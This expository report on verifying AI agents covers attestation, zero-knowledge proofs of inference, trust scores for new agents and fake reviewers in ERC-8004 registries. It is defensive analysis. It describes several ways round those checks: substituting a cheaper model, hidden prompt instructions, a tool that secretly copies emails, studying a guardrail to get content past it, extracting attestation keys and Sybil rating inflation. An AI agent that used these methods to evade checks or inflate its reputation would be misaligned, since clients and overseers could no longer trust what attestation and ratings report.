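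The verifier also needs information from other parties, as Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2026) set out in a draft standard for reference manifests. An endorser, typically the chip's manufacturer, vouches for the hardware and its signing key. A reference value provider supplies the hashes of known-good software.

Omega, a platform for running agents in the cloud, has a protocol that puts these parts together. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, describe it. The client first sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. Software inside the protected area creates a key pair for the coming conversation and asks the processor for a report. The processor then signs the measurement together with three items that the software supplies:

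evidence = Sign(measurement, nonce, hash of the GPU's own report, hash of the session's public key)

The client checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, since otherwise any program could imitate a processor. It also checks that the measurement equals the reference value. If the two differ, this is not the code that somebody examined. If the nonce is wrong, the report may date from before the firm changed its software.

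The session key prevents a relay attack. Without it, a dishonest firm could fetch a genuine report from a machine running the declared software, pass it to the hospital, and receive the patient records on a different machine. Because the report covers the key, the hospital can encrypt its requests so that only the attested software can read them.

### How Omega attests an agent

A single Omega virtual machine holds many agents and separates its software by privilege level. A small monitor runs at the highest level, the management software runs one level below, and the agents and the model service run at the lowest. An agent at that level cannot read another agent's memory or tamper with the monitor. The processor measures the monitor, and each further component is measured as it loads, which creates a chain of measurements from the hardware up to the agent.

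Measuring the whole virtual machine for every task would be slow and would not separate the agent from the platform. Omega therefore attests the platform once. For each task, it then combines stored hashes of the agent's code, the model, any adapters (small sets of extra weights that specialise a model) and the agent's policy with fresh hashes of the input and the result. A hospital could then check that specific code and weights turned a given discharge summary into a given list of billing codes.

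Bodea and colleagues measured 8.3 seconds to attest the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent, a total of about 25 seconds before the first job. Omega can store and reuse most of these results. Each input and output adds about 0.2 seconds.

To measure how much the system slows agents down, the team had them do tasks such as tracking orders on test websites, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Each step took on average 7% longer than on ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, a lighter way to package software. These figures exclude the time spent computing measurements. The prototype also ran without the separation of privilege levels or the measured start-up. The team estimates that the separation would add less than 0.1% to the latency, so leaving it out affects the prototype's security more than its speed.

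Omega's protocol was also checked with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols. The model assumed an attacker who can read, change and drop every network message. Tamarin proved that if a user accepts a report, a genuine Omega instance computed the result. The proof covers the design rather than the prototype's code, and it assumes that the hardware's reports are accurate.

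### What a matching measurement establishes

The hospital learns which code is running, but it learns which weights the model uses only if the software measures them. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), an open-source model server computes a hash of the weights it loads and includes the hash in the evidence. The client can trust this hash because it has verified the server and can read the server's code.

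A hash can show only that two programs are the same, so a match helps only if somebody has examined the reference program. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* describes this limit as "code identity, not benignity", and says a measurement identifies known-good code only when it can be traced to audited source that other people can rebuild into an identical program. If the coding firm supplies the reference value and nobody reads the source, the firm can correctly attest a program that keeps a copy of every patient record.

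Attestation doesn't show competence either, so the firm's untested chatbot would pass every check above. But it can help the hospital tell whether an examiner's test still applies. If the examiner's statement included a hash of the tested weights, the hospital could compare it with the hash in the firm's current evidence and detect a later switch to a cheaper model.

*Attestable Audit* extends this idea to weights that a company wants to keep secret. An auditing program runs a benchmark on the weights inside a protected area and issues a certificate that ties the score to a hash of those weights. The client learns how the model scored without seeing the model, though the score is useful only if the benchmark resembles the client's work.

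The system prompt needs measuring as well. Operators steer most agents with this text, which the model reads before each request, and they can load it after the hardware has taken its measurement. If two firms run the same code and weights, but one has added the line "If two codes fit, choose the one that pays more," their measurements are identical unless the evidence covers the prompt. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the protected area signs a hash that covers the system prompt, the evidence about the weights, the input and the output. The hospital would then know that the prompt had not changed since someone approved it, but a person would still have to check it for instructions like the one about codes.

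### An attested agent that calls an unattested model

Many agents call a model over the network instead of containing one. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran one such agent, OpenClaw, inside a Nitro Enclave, Amazon's protected execution area. This setup let a developer prove that every reply had passed through a guardrail, a program that screens what an agent says or does. The hardware measures the guardrail and an open-source wrapper around it. The developer's own agent stays secret and loads afterwards, so the measurement does not cover it.

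The team changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed report in 100, and the agent's reply in another 100. Verification detected the tampering in all 210 trials, but these are the simplest attacks, and any correct implementation would catch them. Running in the protected area, or enclave, made guardrail checks and replies 25% to 38% slower, and each report took about 98 milliseconds to generate. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour ($0.192 instead of $0.0104), mainly because an enclave has to hold all its software in memory.

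The agent's answers came from GPT-5.1 through an outside service. One of the guardrails also sent text to Llama Guard 3, a safety model, through another company's interface. The hardware could measure the code that made these calls but not the models themselves.

Suppose the medical-coding firm runs its agent in the same kind of enclave and, unlike Jin and colleagues, includes all of its own code in the measurement. The program sends each discharge summary to a model called `med-coder-large` at an outside provider and returns the codes the model assigns. On Monday the provider uses the large model, but on Tuesday it saves money by using a small one under the same name.

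| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's signature | Valid | Valid |
| Nonce and session key | Match | Match |
| Measurement of the firm's program | Matches | Matches |
| Hash of the summary and the codes | Matches | Matches |
| Model that the program asks for | `med-coder-large` | `med-coder-large` |
| Model that answers | Large | Small |

The hospital can check every row except the last. The firm may not know about the switch either. Jin and colleagues suggest that the measured program verify the provider's network certificate, which would rule out an impostor posing as the provider but not a substitution by the provider itself. Ruling out a substitution would require the provider to attest its model server too, and the firm's program to check this evidence before it sends a summary.

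External tools raise the same difficulty. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, places them outside the trusted boundary. If an attested assistant had called postmark-mcp on an ordinary server, the assistant's measurement would have been the same before and after the developer added the code that secretly copied emails.

Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their scheme as proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard recognised only 54% of the unsafe content, so a valid report can accompany a reply that the guardrail should have stopped. A malicious developer can also study the open-source guardrail to find what gets past it.

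### Physical attacks on protected memory

Hardware attestation depends on the manufacturer's signing keys staying inside the chips. In October 2025, researchers published *TEE.fail*, an attack that extracts them. SecurityWeek reports that the attacker needs physical access to the server to place a device between the processor and its memory and record the traffic. The equipment costs less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), and the researchers obtained attestation keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines that still counted as trusted. Two other physical attacks had come out weeks earlier.

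The attack exposes memory that is supposed to stay private. For a relying party, the loss of an attestation key is probably worse, because whoever holds the key can sign a report that lists well-regarded software while the machine runs something else, and the signature will pass. The researchers also used the extracted keys to defeat Nvidia's confidential computing, which let them run AI workloads without its protection.

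Neither Intel nor AMD intends to release a fix, according to SC Media. Nvidia's H100 white paper had already placed sophisticated physical attacks out of scope, as noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes. Bodea and colleagues also exclude physical attacks from Omega's guarantees.

This exclusion of physical attacks is harder to accept when the attester itself may be dishonest than when a company wants to protect its data from a cloud provider with guarded buildings and a reputation to lose. If the coding firm keeps its agent on a server in its own office, it has the physical access it needs to tamper with the machine. If it rents a machine from a large cloud provider, it would need an accomplice in the data centre. The hospital should therefore ask where the machine is and who can open it, because a valid signature does not show either.

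According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a relying party also has to trust the processor's manufacturer, the developers of its firmware and the service that verifies the evidence. For high-stakes decisions, the paper suggests using protected hardware from more than one vendor.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's computation

A client that does not want to rely on a chip could ask for a mathematical proof instead. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights W without revealing them. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim to prove as

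y = F(W, x, r)

where y is the reply, x the prompt, r a random seed that the provider did not choose, and F the model's exact calculation. In a zero-knowledge proof, the client can check this claim without learning W. Zhou's replay needs no special chip either, but the verifier has to run the model itself, which it cannot do if the weights are secret.

Until recently, proving a large model's replies took too long to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of about 18 days to prove a reply of 2,000 tokens with zkLLM, a system from 2024, and calls the approach impractical. The estimate multiplies the 803 seconds that zkLLM needs to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model by the number of tokens in the reply. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) instead divides the same 803 seconds across a prompt of 2,048 tokens, which gives 0.39 seconds per token. The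 18-day estimate therefore assumes a separate proof for each token, but newer systems can prove a whole sequence at once.

Proofs have also become faster. Solberg's Sable proves replies from models with public weights. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026 with partners at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, also hides the weights. The start-up Attestable reports its own figures.

| System | Model | GPU | Tokens proved per second | Size of a proof |
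|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | A100 | 2.6 | Under 200 kB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | 44 | 135 MiB |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | H100 | 53 | 4.4–7.9 MiB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, of which about 17 billion work on each token | H100 | 110 | 19 MB |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the systems differ in hardware, security level and text length. Attestable's row comes from a company blog post, and nobody outside the company can check it yet. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that the company has not published its code.

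Proofs still add far more overhead than attestation. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a reply as to compute it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts FlashProve's GPU cost at 72 to 94 times that of ordinary serving, and the client needs about 17 seconds to check each proof. By comparison, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead of a confidential GPU below 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. Some buyers could still afford proofs. Solberg estimates 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, so a hospital would pay $64 a day for 1,000 summaries of that length.

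The proofs also cover a slightly different model from the one most providers run. Models normally use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary from one run to the next, so these systems prove a version that uses whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 agrees with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. The effect on answer quality seems smaller. On two standard tests, its versions of two newer Qwen3 models score within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that a provider serving the floating-point version may be unable to produce a proof even though it did nothing wrong.

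FlashProve handles texts of at most 1,024 tokens and does not cover random sampling, which many services use to vary their answers. According to Solberg, each proof checks only one token by default. Sable covers an entire reply and texts of up to 16,384 tokens, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge and would gradually leak secret weights. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) adds that when the weights are secret, a valid proof does not guarantee that a model of the declared size produced the output.

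In the hospital's case, a proof could supply the missing last row of the table. If the hospital held the commitment to the large model, the small model's answers on Tuesday would fail the check. The proof would not cover the firm's own program or its tools, so the hospital would still want attestation for those.

### Inheriting the record of identical software

Signatures tie a track record to whoever holds the key, so a new firm starts without one. Attestation can tie the track record to the software instead. Suppose twenty hospitals have used the same coding agent, and their auditors found errors in 2% of 10,000 records. A new firm sets up a twenty-first copy, and its attestation evidence shows the same measurement. A hospital that has never heard of the firm can then expect errors in around 2% of similar records. The hospitals would need to pool their results, perhaps in a public record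 such as the validation registry of ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for agents.

This works only if the measurement covers everything that affects the work. Jin and colleagues' system is a good counterexample, because every agent inside their wrapper has the same measurement, whatever the developer loaded afterwards. A registry that attached reputations to that measurement would give a dishonest agent the good name of all the honest ones. A safer scheme would look up the record under a combined hash:

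record key = hash(code, weights, adapters, system prompt, settings, tools, memory)

This hash can directly include tools that run inside the protected area. A tool on another machine would need its own attestation. If it cannot provide one, the record describes how the agent performed with the tool as it was at the time.

Memory is the hardest part of an agent to attest. Many agents store notes from earlier jobs for later use, and Bodea and colleagues observe that changing these notes can change what an agent does next. Omega encrypts the notes and detects attempts to restore an older version, but it does not list them among the parts it measures. If it did measure them, no two copies of an agent would have the same hash after a week, because the notes change with every job.

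A new copy starts with empty notes, so it should be compared with the older copies on their first jobs. If those copies reached 2% only after learning how each hospital's doctors write, the new copy will do worse than its inherited record. The firm could copy the notes from an experienced agent, but they might contain another hospital's patient data or an instruction that somebody planted.

Any change to the software produces a new hash with no track record, so an honest publisher loses its reputation whenever it fixes a bug, and a dishonest one can discard a bad reputation by making a small change. Letting small updates keep the old record would help the honest publisher, but it would also have let the malicious version of postmark-mcp inherit the reputation of the clean versions.

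## Starting scores for unknown agents in AgentMesh and other schemes

New agents have no record, and an old agent may lose its record when its software changes. A system that compares trust scores with a threshold therefore has to choose a starting score for such agents. Microsoft's AgentMesh, software that agents use to check each other's identity and decide whom to deal with, gives every newly registered agent 500 points out of 1,000. Cooperation requires 700 by default.

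### Scores and tiers in AgentMesh

Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), a draft specification from the company's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, divides the scale into five tiers:

| Tier | Score | Default communication with other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Verified partner | 900–1000 | Full |
| Trusted | 700–899 | Full |
| Standard | 500–699 | Restricted |
| Probationary | 300–499 | Denied |
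| Untrusted | 0–299 | Denied |

A newcomer therefore starts with the lowest score in the standard tier, which is also the level at which the software starts issuing warnings. The draft recommends that scores fall when nobody has verified an agent for a while, but it lets each developer set the rate. An agent that waits too long for its first job could drop to 499 and lose even its restricted access.

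The score combines five dimensions. Policy compliance and security posture count for 25% each, output quality for 20%, and resource efficiency and collaboration health for 15% each. If the score is a plain weighted average, an agent with perfect marks for everything except output quality, where it has zero, gets

1000 × (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.15) + 0 × 0.20 = 800

and counts as trusted. A medical-coding agent could follow every rule, get every code wrong and still pass the threshold of 700. The draft gives the weights but no method for measuring the dimensions, so it is unclear what output quality should be for an agent that has not produced any output.

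### An agent refused at 700

Before two agents cooperate, one sends the other a random challenge, which expires after 30 seconds. The other signs it with its private key. The first agent checks the signature against the public key in a registry, then checks the score, and finally checks that the other agent has the permissions it needs.

In an example from Microsoft, an agent called `did:mesh:bbb` is registered and active, has a valid signature, and has permission to read data. Its score is 500, the starting score, so the handshake fails with the message "Trust score 500 below required 700". The example gives no sign that the agent has done anything wrong.

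An agent can report its own trust score during the handshake, but the draft allows only the score in the registry to be used for access decisions. This rule is sensible because AgentMesh's version of the Agent Card also has a trust-score field, which defaults to 1.0, the maximum on its scale, so a publisher who left the field unchanged would be advertising perfect trust.

A newcomer could instead ask others to vouch for it. AgentMesh has a registry of endorsements, and an agent may accept a lower score for a peer that a trusted authority has endorsed. But endorsements are unsigned in version 1.0 of the draft, which warns that malicious endorsers can make up claims.

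The only other way for a newcomer to raise its score is to complete tasks. The package page for AgentMesh on PyPI, the public registry for Python code, shows a score rising from 820 to 838 after one task, with 10 points for policy compliance, 5 for success and 3 for the absence of violations. At that rate, a newcomer would need 12 tasks to get from 500 to 700, all from agents that accept a score below 700. Operators can set a lower requirement, but if all of them keep the default, the newcomer never gets its first task.

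*Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, describes a lower starting point. The toolkit sorts agents into four "rings" of access, and new agents are supposed to start in Ring 3, where they can only read data inside a sandbox. But Ring 3 is for scores below 400, so an agent with AgentMesh's default of 500 would be in Ring 2, which has standard access to tools. Operators can change these settings, and one who uses both parts of the toolkit should check which rule applies, because that determines whether an unobserved agent can change anything.

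AgentMesh also monitors agents after it admits them. By default, it isolates an agent for 15 minutes after 20 failed tool calls in a row, which will catch a crashed program. But a single success resets the count, so an incompetent agent that fails 19 of every 20 calls could continue indefinitely.

### What a score of 500 means without observations

Suppose one agent has done 1,000 jobs and failed at half of them, while another registered this morning. A score of 500 would suit both, the first because it is known to be unreliable and the second because it may be excellent or useless.

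A standard statistical model, the Beta model, makes the difference visible. It is not AgentMesh's formula, but it can produce scores on the same scale:

score = 1000 × (a + s) / (a + b + s + f)

Here s is the number of successes and f the number of failures. The numbers a and b express the starting belief, and they work like imaginary successes and failures that the system counts before the first real job. With a = b = 1, every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible at the start. With a = b = 10, the system begins fairly confident that the rate is somewhere near 50%. Both choices give a newcomer 500, but they respond very differently to the same successes:

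| Successes, with no failures | Score with a = b = 1 | Score with a = b = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | 667 | 524 |
| 2 | **750** | 545 |
| 5 | 857 | 600 |
| 13 | 933 | 697 |
| 14 | 938 | **706** |

An agent needs two successes to pass 700 under the weak starting belief and fourteen under the strong one. A specification that gives only a starting score of 500 omits the strength of that belief, which determines how quickly an unknown agent gains access.

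The choice involves a trade-off between speed and safety. A cheap agent that is right 60% of the time has a 36% chance of succeeding at its first two jobs and so reaching 700 under the weak belief, but a less than 0.1% chance of succeeding at its first fourteen. However, even an excellent agent that is right 95% of the time has only about a 49% chance of succeeding at all fourteen, and it needs two or three more successes to make up for each failure.

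If a and b were based on how newcomers usually turn out, malicious skills could still clear a threshold of 700. Koi's first audit of ClawHub found no sign of malice in 88% of the skills. If "success" means being harmless, a = 8.8 and b = 1.2 would encode that finding, and every unknown skill, including the malicious ones, would start at 880.

The estimate of 880 would have been reasonable, and the mistake would have been to use 700 for every purpose. If a good job gains the client G and a bad one costs it L, hiring an agent with success probability p pays off on average when

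p > L / (G + L)

A threshold of 700 is right when a failure loses about 2.3 times as much as a success earns. If one bad batch of billing codes costs a hospital 50 times what a good batch saves, the threshold should be about 980, so an agent that is acceptable for other jobs may be too risky for this one.

All of this assumes that clients notice failures. Suppose they notice only a quarter of an agent's errors and count the rest as successes. The agent that is right 60% of the time then appears to succeed at 90% of its jobs, since 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.90. Its score would settle at around 900, the level of a verified partner. Mittal's "confident-wrong" answers are the kind of error a client would miss.

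### Cairn's separate measure of confidence

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a system that lets agents look up a tool, data source or other agent before using it and rate it afterwards. Cairn uses a Beta model with a = b = 1, but reports a confidence level next to the score to distinguish an unknown agent from a mediocre one.

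Each rating is a number from 0 to 1, with a weight that reflects how strong the evidence is. The influence of a rating halves every three days. If n is the total weight that remains and μ is the Beta estimate of quality, Cairn computes

confidence c = n / (n + 3)

score = c × μ + (1 − c) × 0.5

An entity without ratings has a score of 0.5 and a confidence of 0, which Chard and colleagues describe as "no signal". One rating can't move the score far, and even the worst possible rating lowers it only to 0.458.

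The fading puts agents that work irregularly at a disadvantage. Five perfect ratings in quick succession would raise a newcomer to 0.72, but without another rating the score would fall to 0.63 after three days and 0.51 after ten. An agent would need about one perfect rating a day to stay near 0.7. One that prepares annual tax returns would start each spring with about the same score as an unknown agent.

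Newcomers are also hard to find. Cairn's recommendations leave out anything with a confidence below 0.3. A newcomer needs two full-weight ratings to pass that level, so its first clients have to find it some other way.

Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in simulations with 100 random seeds, using a constant of 5 instead of 3 in the confidence formula. Some of the simulated agents were dishonest or unreliable:

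- For faulty agents, which were right only some of the time, the final scores differed from their true accuracy by 0.017 on average.
- Colluders gave each other top ratings and everyone else zero. The system detected them as long as they were a minority, and failed soon after they were not.
- Slanderers rated all other agents zero. They caused almost no false accusations while they were a minority, but when they approached half of the population, the system flagged nearly all honest agents.
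- Camouflaged agents worked correctly at first and then gave only wrong answers. The system caught 95% of them within the simulated period and the rest in longer runs.

These results depend on most raters being honest, and a single attacker could outnumber them by registering many identities, each with its own starting score. The honest raters in the simulation also always know whether an answer was right, but the users of postmark-mcp did not know that the tool was copying their emails and would have kept giving it good ratings.

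Another experiment varied how agents chose their partners. The persistent liars in it always gave wrong answers. The F1 scores show how well the system identified them:

| How agents chose partners | F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| With probability in proportion to the score | 0.94 |
| Only among partners with a score of at least 0.5 and confidence of at least 0.2 | 0.07 |

The strict filter did worst because agents stopped using low-rated partners and so got no new evidence about them. The low figure does not mean that the liars did a lot of damage, since an agent without clients can't mislead anyone. The filter is a greater problem for honest agents, because an unrated one has a confidence of 0 and fails before it has done anything. AgentMesh's threshold of 700 works similarly, and an operator who wants to learn about newcomers has to send them some work despite their scores.

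Chard and colleagues also tried Cairn outside the simulation, on 5,000 agents from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. For most of them, a language model rated three comments. The ratings barely correlated with the agents' upvotes (r = 0.03), so popularity would have been a poor substitute for a record. Three ratings at half weight could move a score by at most 0.07, which seems appropriate for so little evidence. But the test covered only the quality of comments, and an agent that writes good comments may still be bad at other work.

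### Personal ratings and borrowed reputations

A marketplace can also do without a default score. *Anduin* (2026) gives each buyer its own ratings, computed from the payments of other buyers who use some of the same providers. A new provider stays unrated until one of those buyers adopts it. This avoids inventing a score but leaves open which buyer should try a new provider first.

RepuLink, the system in *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (2026), calculates a newcomer's starting reputation from the reputations of those who endorse it. It was tested on data from Epinions, a consumer-review site whose members could declare trust in each other. Three new members each had 50 endorsers. The first member's endorsers mostly had high reputations, the second's had a normal spread, and the third's mostly had low ones. The new members' starting reputations followed those of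 their endorsers.

This confirms that the formula passes reputation on, but not that members with reputable endorsers behaved better later, which a client would want to know. A newcomer with 50 endorsers is also not really unknown, and a small firm with a good agent but no contacts would gain little from such a scheme.

### Two IETF drafts with opposite approaches

Individuals have proposed rules for unknown agents in drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and such drafts are not adopted standards. They expire after six months at most, and the IETF says to cite them only as "work in progress".

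*NHE Constrained Bootstrap* (Ruvalcaba, 2026) bases an agent's authority on what the agent declares about itself. When a non-human entity (NHE) joins a system, it examines its own hardware and software and lists its computing resources, the kinds of action it can perform and the models it can run. It signs this manifest and sends it to a coordinator, the software that hands out work. The coordinator compares the declared resources with numerical thresholds and assigns the entity a tier. From then on, it sends the entity only tasks that the tier allows and the manifest covers.

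The purpose is mainly to prevent accidents, such as sending a command for a robot arm to a machine that is not cleared to move one. This may work well for a company that connects its own machines, because it has no reason to lie about them. A stranger has a reason to lie if a more impressive manifest leads to a higher tier. The manifest's signature, like the one on a signed Agent Card, does not make its contents true.

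Ruvalcaba acknowledges that a self-description may be false. The draft recommends, but does not require, giving each entity a test task with a known answer. The coordinator then demotes or isolates an entity that fails. Without the test, a false manifest could determine an entity's permissions from the first day. The draft gives no values for the thresholds and leaves the message format to a later version.

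*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) separates identity from behaviour. In AGTP, a proposed protocol for agents, each agent has a tier, which shows how strongly its identity has been verified, and a score from 0 to 1, which reflects its behaviour. A Tier 1 agent has, for example, proved that its publisher controls a particular web domain. In Tier 2, the publisher merely states which organisation the agent belongs to. Tier 3 is for experiments. A Tier 1 agent with a bad history might score 0.30, and a well-behaved Tier 2 agent 0.85.

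New agents should start between 0.40 and 0.60, a band that Hood calls neutral. An agent with a mixed history could have the same score. To distinguish the two, the draft allows but does not require issuers to publish the parts of the score separately and mark a part as "null" when there is too little data for it. If behavioural history is marked "null", a client can tell that the neutral score is not based on observations.

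The draft also recommends a maximum age for scores, from 24 hours for simple queries down to 30 seconds for purchases. This helps a client notice a sudden drop in an agent's score, but it is of little use for a newcomer, because an issuer can recalculate the same 0.50 every 30 seconds without any new information about the agent.

Each issuer decides how to compute the score. Hood compares issuers to credit bureaus, which keep their formulas secret and may disagree about the same person. The client decides what a given score permits, so AGTP would standardise how issuers report trust in a newcomer, but not how much trust to give. Hood's October 2026 version is still an individual submission.

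### Small jobs first

Some of the difficulty comes from treating access as a single yes-or-no decision. Tomašev and colleagues propose graduated authority, in which a low-trust agent can work, but only with mandatory oversight and limits on the value of its transactions. The limits loosen as its reputation grows. For sensitive work such as healthcare, they would grant access only while a task lasts and, where appropriate, require a person's approval. If an agent's reputation suddenly drops, the system should cancel its permissions at once.

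The hospital could start an unknown coding agent on 20 discharge summaries with patients' names removed and have a clerk check every code. If the results were good, it could send 200 more and check a sample. This would give the agent its first job and let the hospital collect evidence at limited risk. The hospital would have to pay for the clerk's time, but the checks would also catch errors that would otherwise go unnoticed and inflate the agent's score.

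Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Suppose the coding agent gets 99% of simple cases right but only 60% of complicated ones. After 100 simple cases with one error, the Beta model with a = b = 1 gives it a score of 980. A hospital that relied on that score might stop checking just when the complicated cases began. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because a cautious client naturally gives a newcomer easy work.

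*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) therefore proposes keeping a separate record for each type of task and noting how strictly the results were checked. In its example, a client wants a security audit of software that handles $10 million. One candidate has completed 500 debugging tasks with 92% success, confirmed by automated tests. The other has completed only 50 debugging tasks with 88% success, but also 30 security audits with 85% success, confirmed by human experts. A combined score would favour the first candidate, while a client that looked only at audits would choose the second, whose record is shorter but relevant.

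The proposal is still an untested concept, and keeping a separate record for each type of task brings back the bootstrap problem whenever an agent tries a new type. An agent with hundreds of successful debugging jobs becomes a newcomer again when it applies for its first audit. The more narrowly a system defines its task types, the more often this happens. Chishti and colleagues suggest that agents without a relevant record could put up a larger stake, work in a sandbox or complete demonstration tasks, and they leave the best combination to future experiments.

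## Fake reviewers in the ERC-8004 agent registries

Cairn's ratings depended on most raters being honest, but a Sybil attacker can outvote honest raters by creating enough fake identities. The ERC-8004 standard lets agents register and rate each other on a public blockchain, and its use has produced enough data to see how often this may happen.

### Three registries

A blockchain is a ledger of which many computers keep matching copies, and Ethereum's can also run small programs called smart contracts. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, August 2025) proposed three registries, built as smart contracts, to help A2A agents deal with unfamiliar agents. The identity registry gives each agent a permanent number that links to its manifest. The reputation registry publishes clients' feedback. The validation registry records independent checks, in which somebody reruns a job with money at stake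 or verifies a hardware attestation, then reports a result from 0 to 100.

The contracts now in use differ from that first draft. An owner registers an agent by sending a transaction from a blockchain account and receives a numbered token. The owner can attach the address of a registration file listing the agent's name, description and services, but registration doesn't require one.

In the draft, an agent that accepted a task authorised the client in advance to leave feedback. The current contract lets any account rate an agent, except that agent's owner and authorised operators. The reviewer need not have used the agent. The draft rule would have kept out strangers, but an agent could still have authorised accounts that its owner controlled.

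A feedback record contains a number, two free-text tags and sometimes a link to evidence. The registry has no official score. A client names the reviewers to include, and the contract returns the average of their ratings.

### Why the standard leaves trust to the client

De Rossi and colleagues want security to be "proportional to value at risk", with examples ranging from ordering a pizza to a medical diagnosis. Client feedback may be enough for the pizza, while a hospital could insist on a validated result, and no single score would suit both. The blockchain keeps a history that nobody can delete, but they expect most scoring to happen outside it, where storage is cheaper and scoring services, auditors and insurers can compete.

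This division of labour makes sense if the services have honest feedback and the stronger checks exist. But in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found no validation registry in use on the main networks up to 13 May 2026, so the hospital would have had the same kind of evidence as the person ordering a pizza.

### Registered agents and functional ones

Xiong and colleagues published their study in June and revised it in October. It covers Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, a cheaper network built on Ethereum, from the registries' launch to 13 May. They fetched every registration file at the end of this period. They counted an agent as functional if its file loaded, carried the exact type label the standard prescribes, and declared at least one service.

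| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Functional agents | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with no address for a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |

That makes roughly 12,000 functional agents out of 173,473. The true number could be lower, because an agent can declare a service that never responds. It could also be higher, because a quarter of the agents on Base had a file without the exact label, and some of those agents may work.

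Most of the others are probably placeholders rather than frauds. Platforms register agents in bulk for their users, and an account associated with the platform Nookplot transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 tokens to other addresses. On BSC, about half of all registrations use the same trading agent template.

On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no address for a registration file, so a client could not have found their services through the registry.

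### What it costs to change a score

Reviewers use the number in a feedback record in different ways. Some rate from 0 to 5, others rate from 0 to 100, and 730 records on Base give an agent's revenue, so an average over all the records has no clear meaning.

It is also easy to manipulate, because the contract accepts numbers up to 10³⁸ in either direction. If an agent has n ratings with mean m, one more rating can move the mean to any target τ:

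v = (n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring the mean to zero.

A cap of 100 on each rating would stop this trick, but an attacker could still submit several top ratings. The number needed to lift the mean to τ is

k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ), rounded up.

An agent with four ratings that average 85 needs two more ratings of 100 to reach 90. Xiong and colleagues calculated that the median agent needs only one. The median fee for a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base.

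On Base, the median agent among those with traceable payments had received $0.70, 259 times the fee. The attack is therefore cheap, but there was usually little to steal. The attack works only on clients that average everyone's ratings, which the specification advises against. Clients are meant to choose reviewers they trust, but a client new to the market doesn't know any, so the bootstrap problem applies to reviewers as well as agents.

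Very little of the feedback includes evidence that the reviewer used the agent. Depending on the network, 98.7% to 100% of the records had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the type of transfer used by x402, a common protocol for payments between agents.

### Ten identities that praise each other

Suppose a developer opens ten accounts on Base and registers one agent from each. Each account then rates the other nine agents 100. The contract accepts all 90 ratings because no account has rated its own agent. At $0.0027 each, the ratings cost about 24 cents, plus registration fees.

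Each agent now has nine ratings with an average of 100, which puts it ahead of an honest agent whose 20 real clients gave it an average of 92. If one of the ten cheats its first real client and that client gives it 0, its average is still 90.

### How the study looked for coordinated reviewers

An account needs some of the network's own currency to pay fees, so somebody has to send it funds before it can post a rating. Xiong and colleagues identified the account that first funded each reviewer, then traced that account's first funder, and so on to the original source. They flagged reviewers who shared a source, even on different networks. In the example, the developer's ten accounts would be flagged if one wallet had funded them all.

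| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect on the score of agents with other feedback | +11.0 | −9.1 | −0.2 |

In the last row, flagged reviewers raised scores on Ethereum but lowered them on BSC, which would be surprising if they were all selling praise. One group of 20 reviewers on BSC gave a score of 70 in 73% of its ratings. On Ethereum, flagged reviewers inflated scores mostly for functional agents, the ones a client might hire. On Base, they rated almost every agent, including those with no file.

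### How far the detection can err
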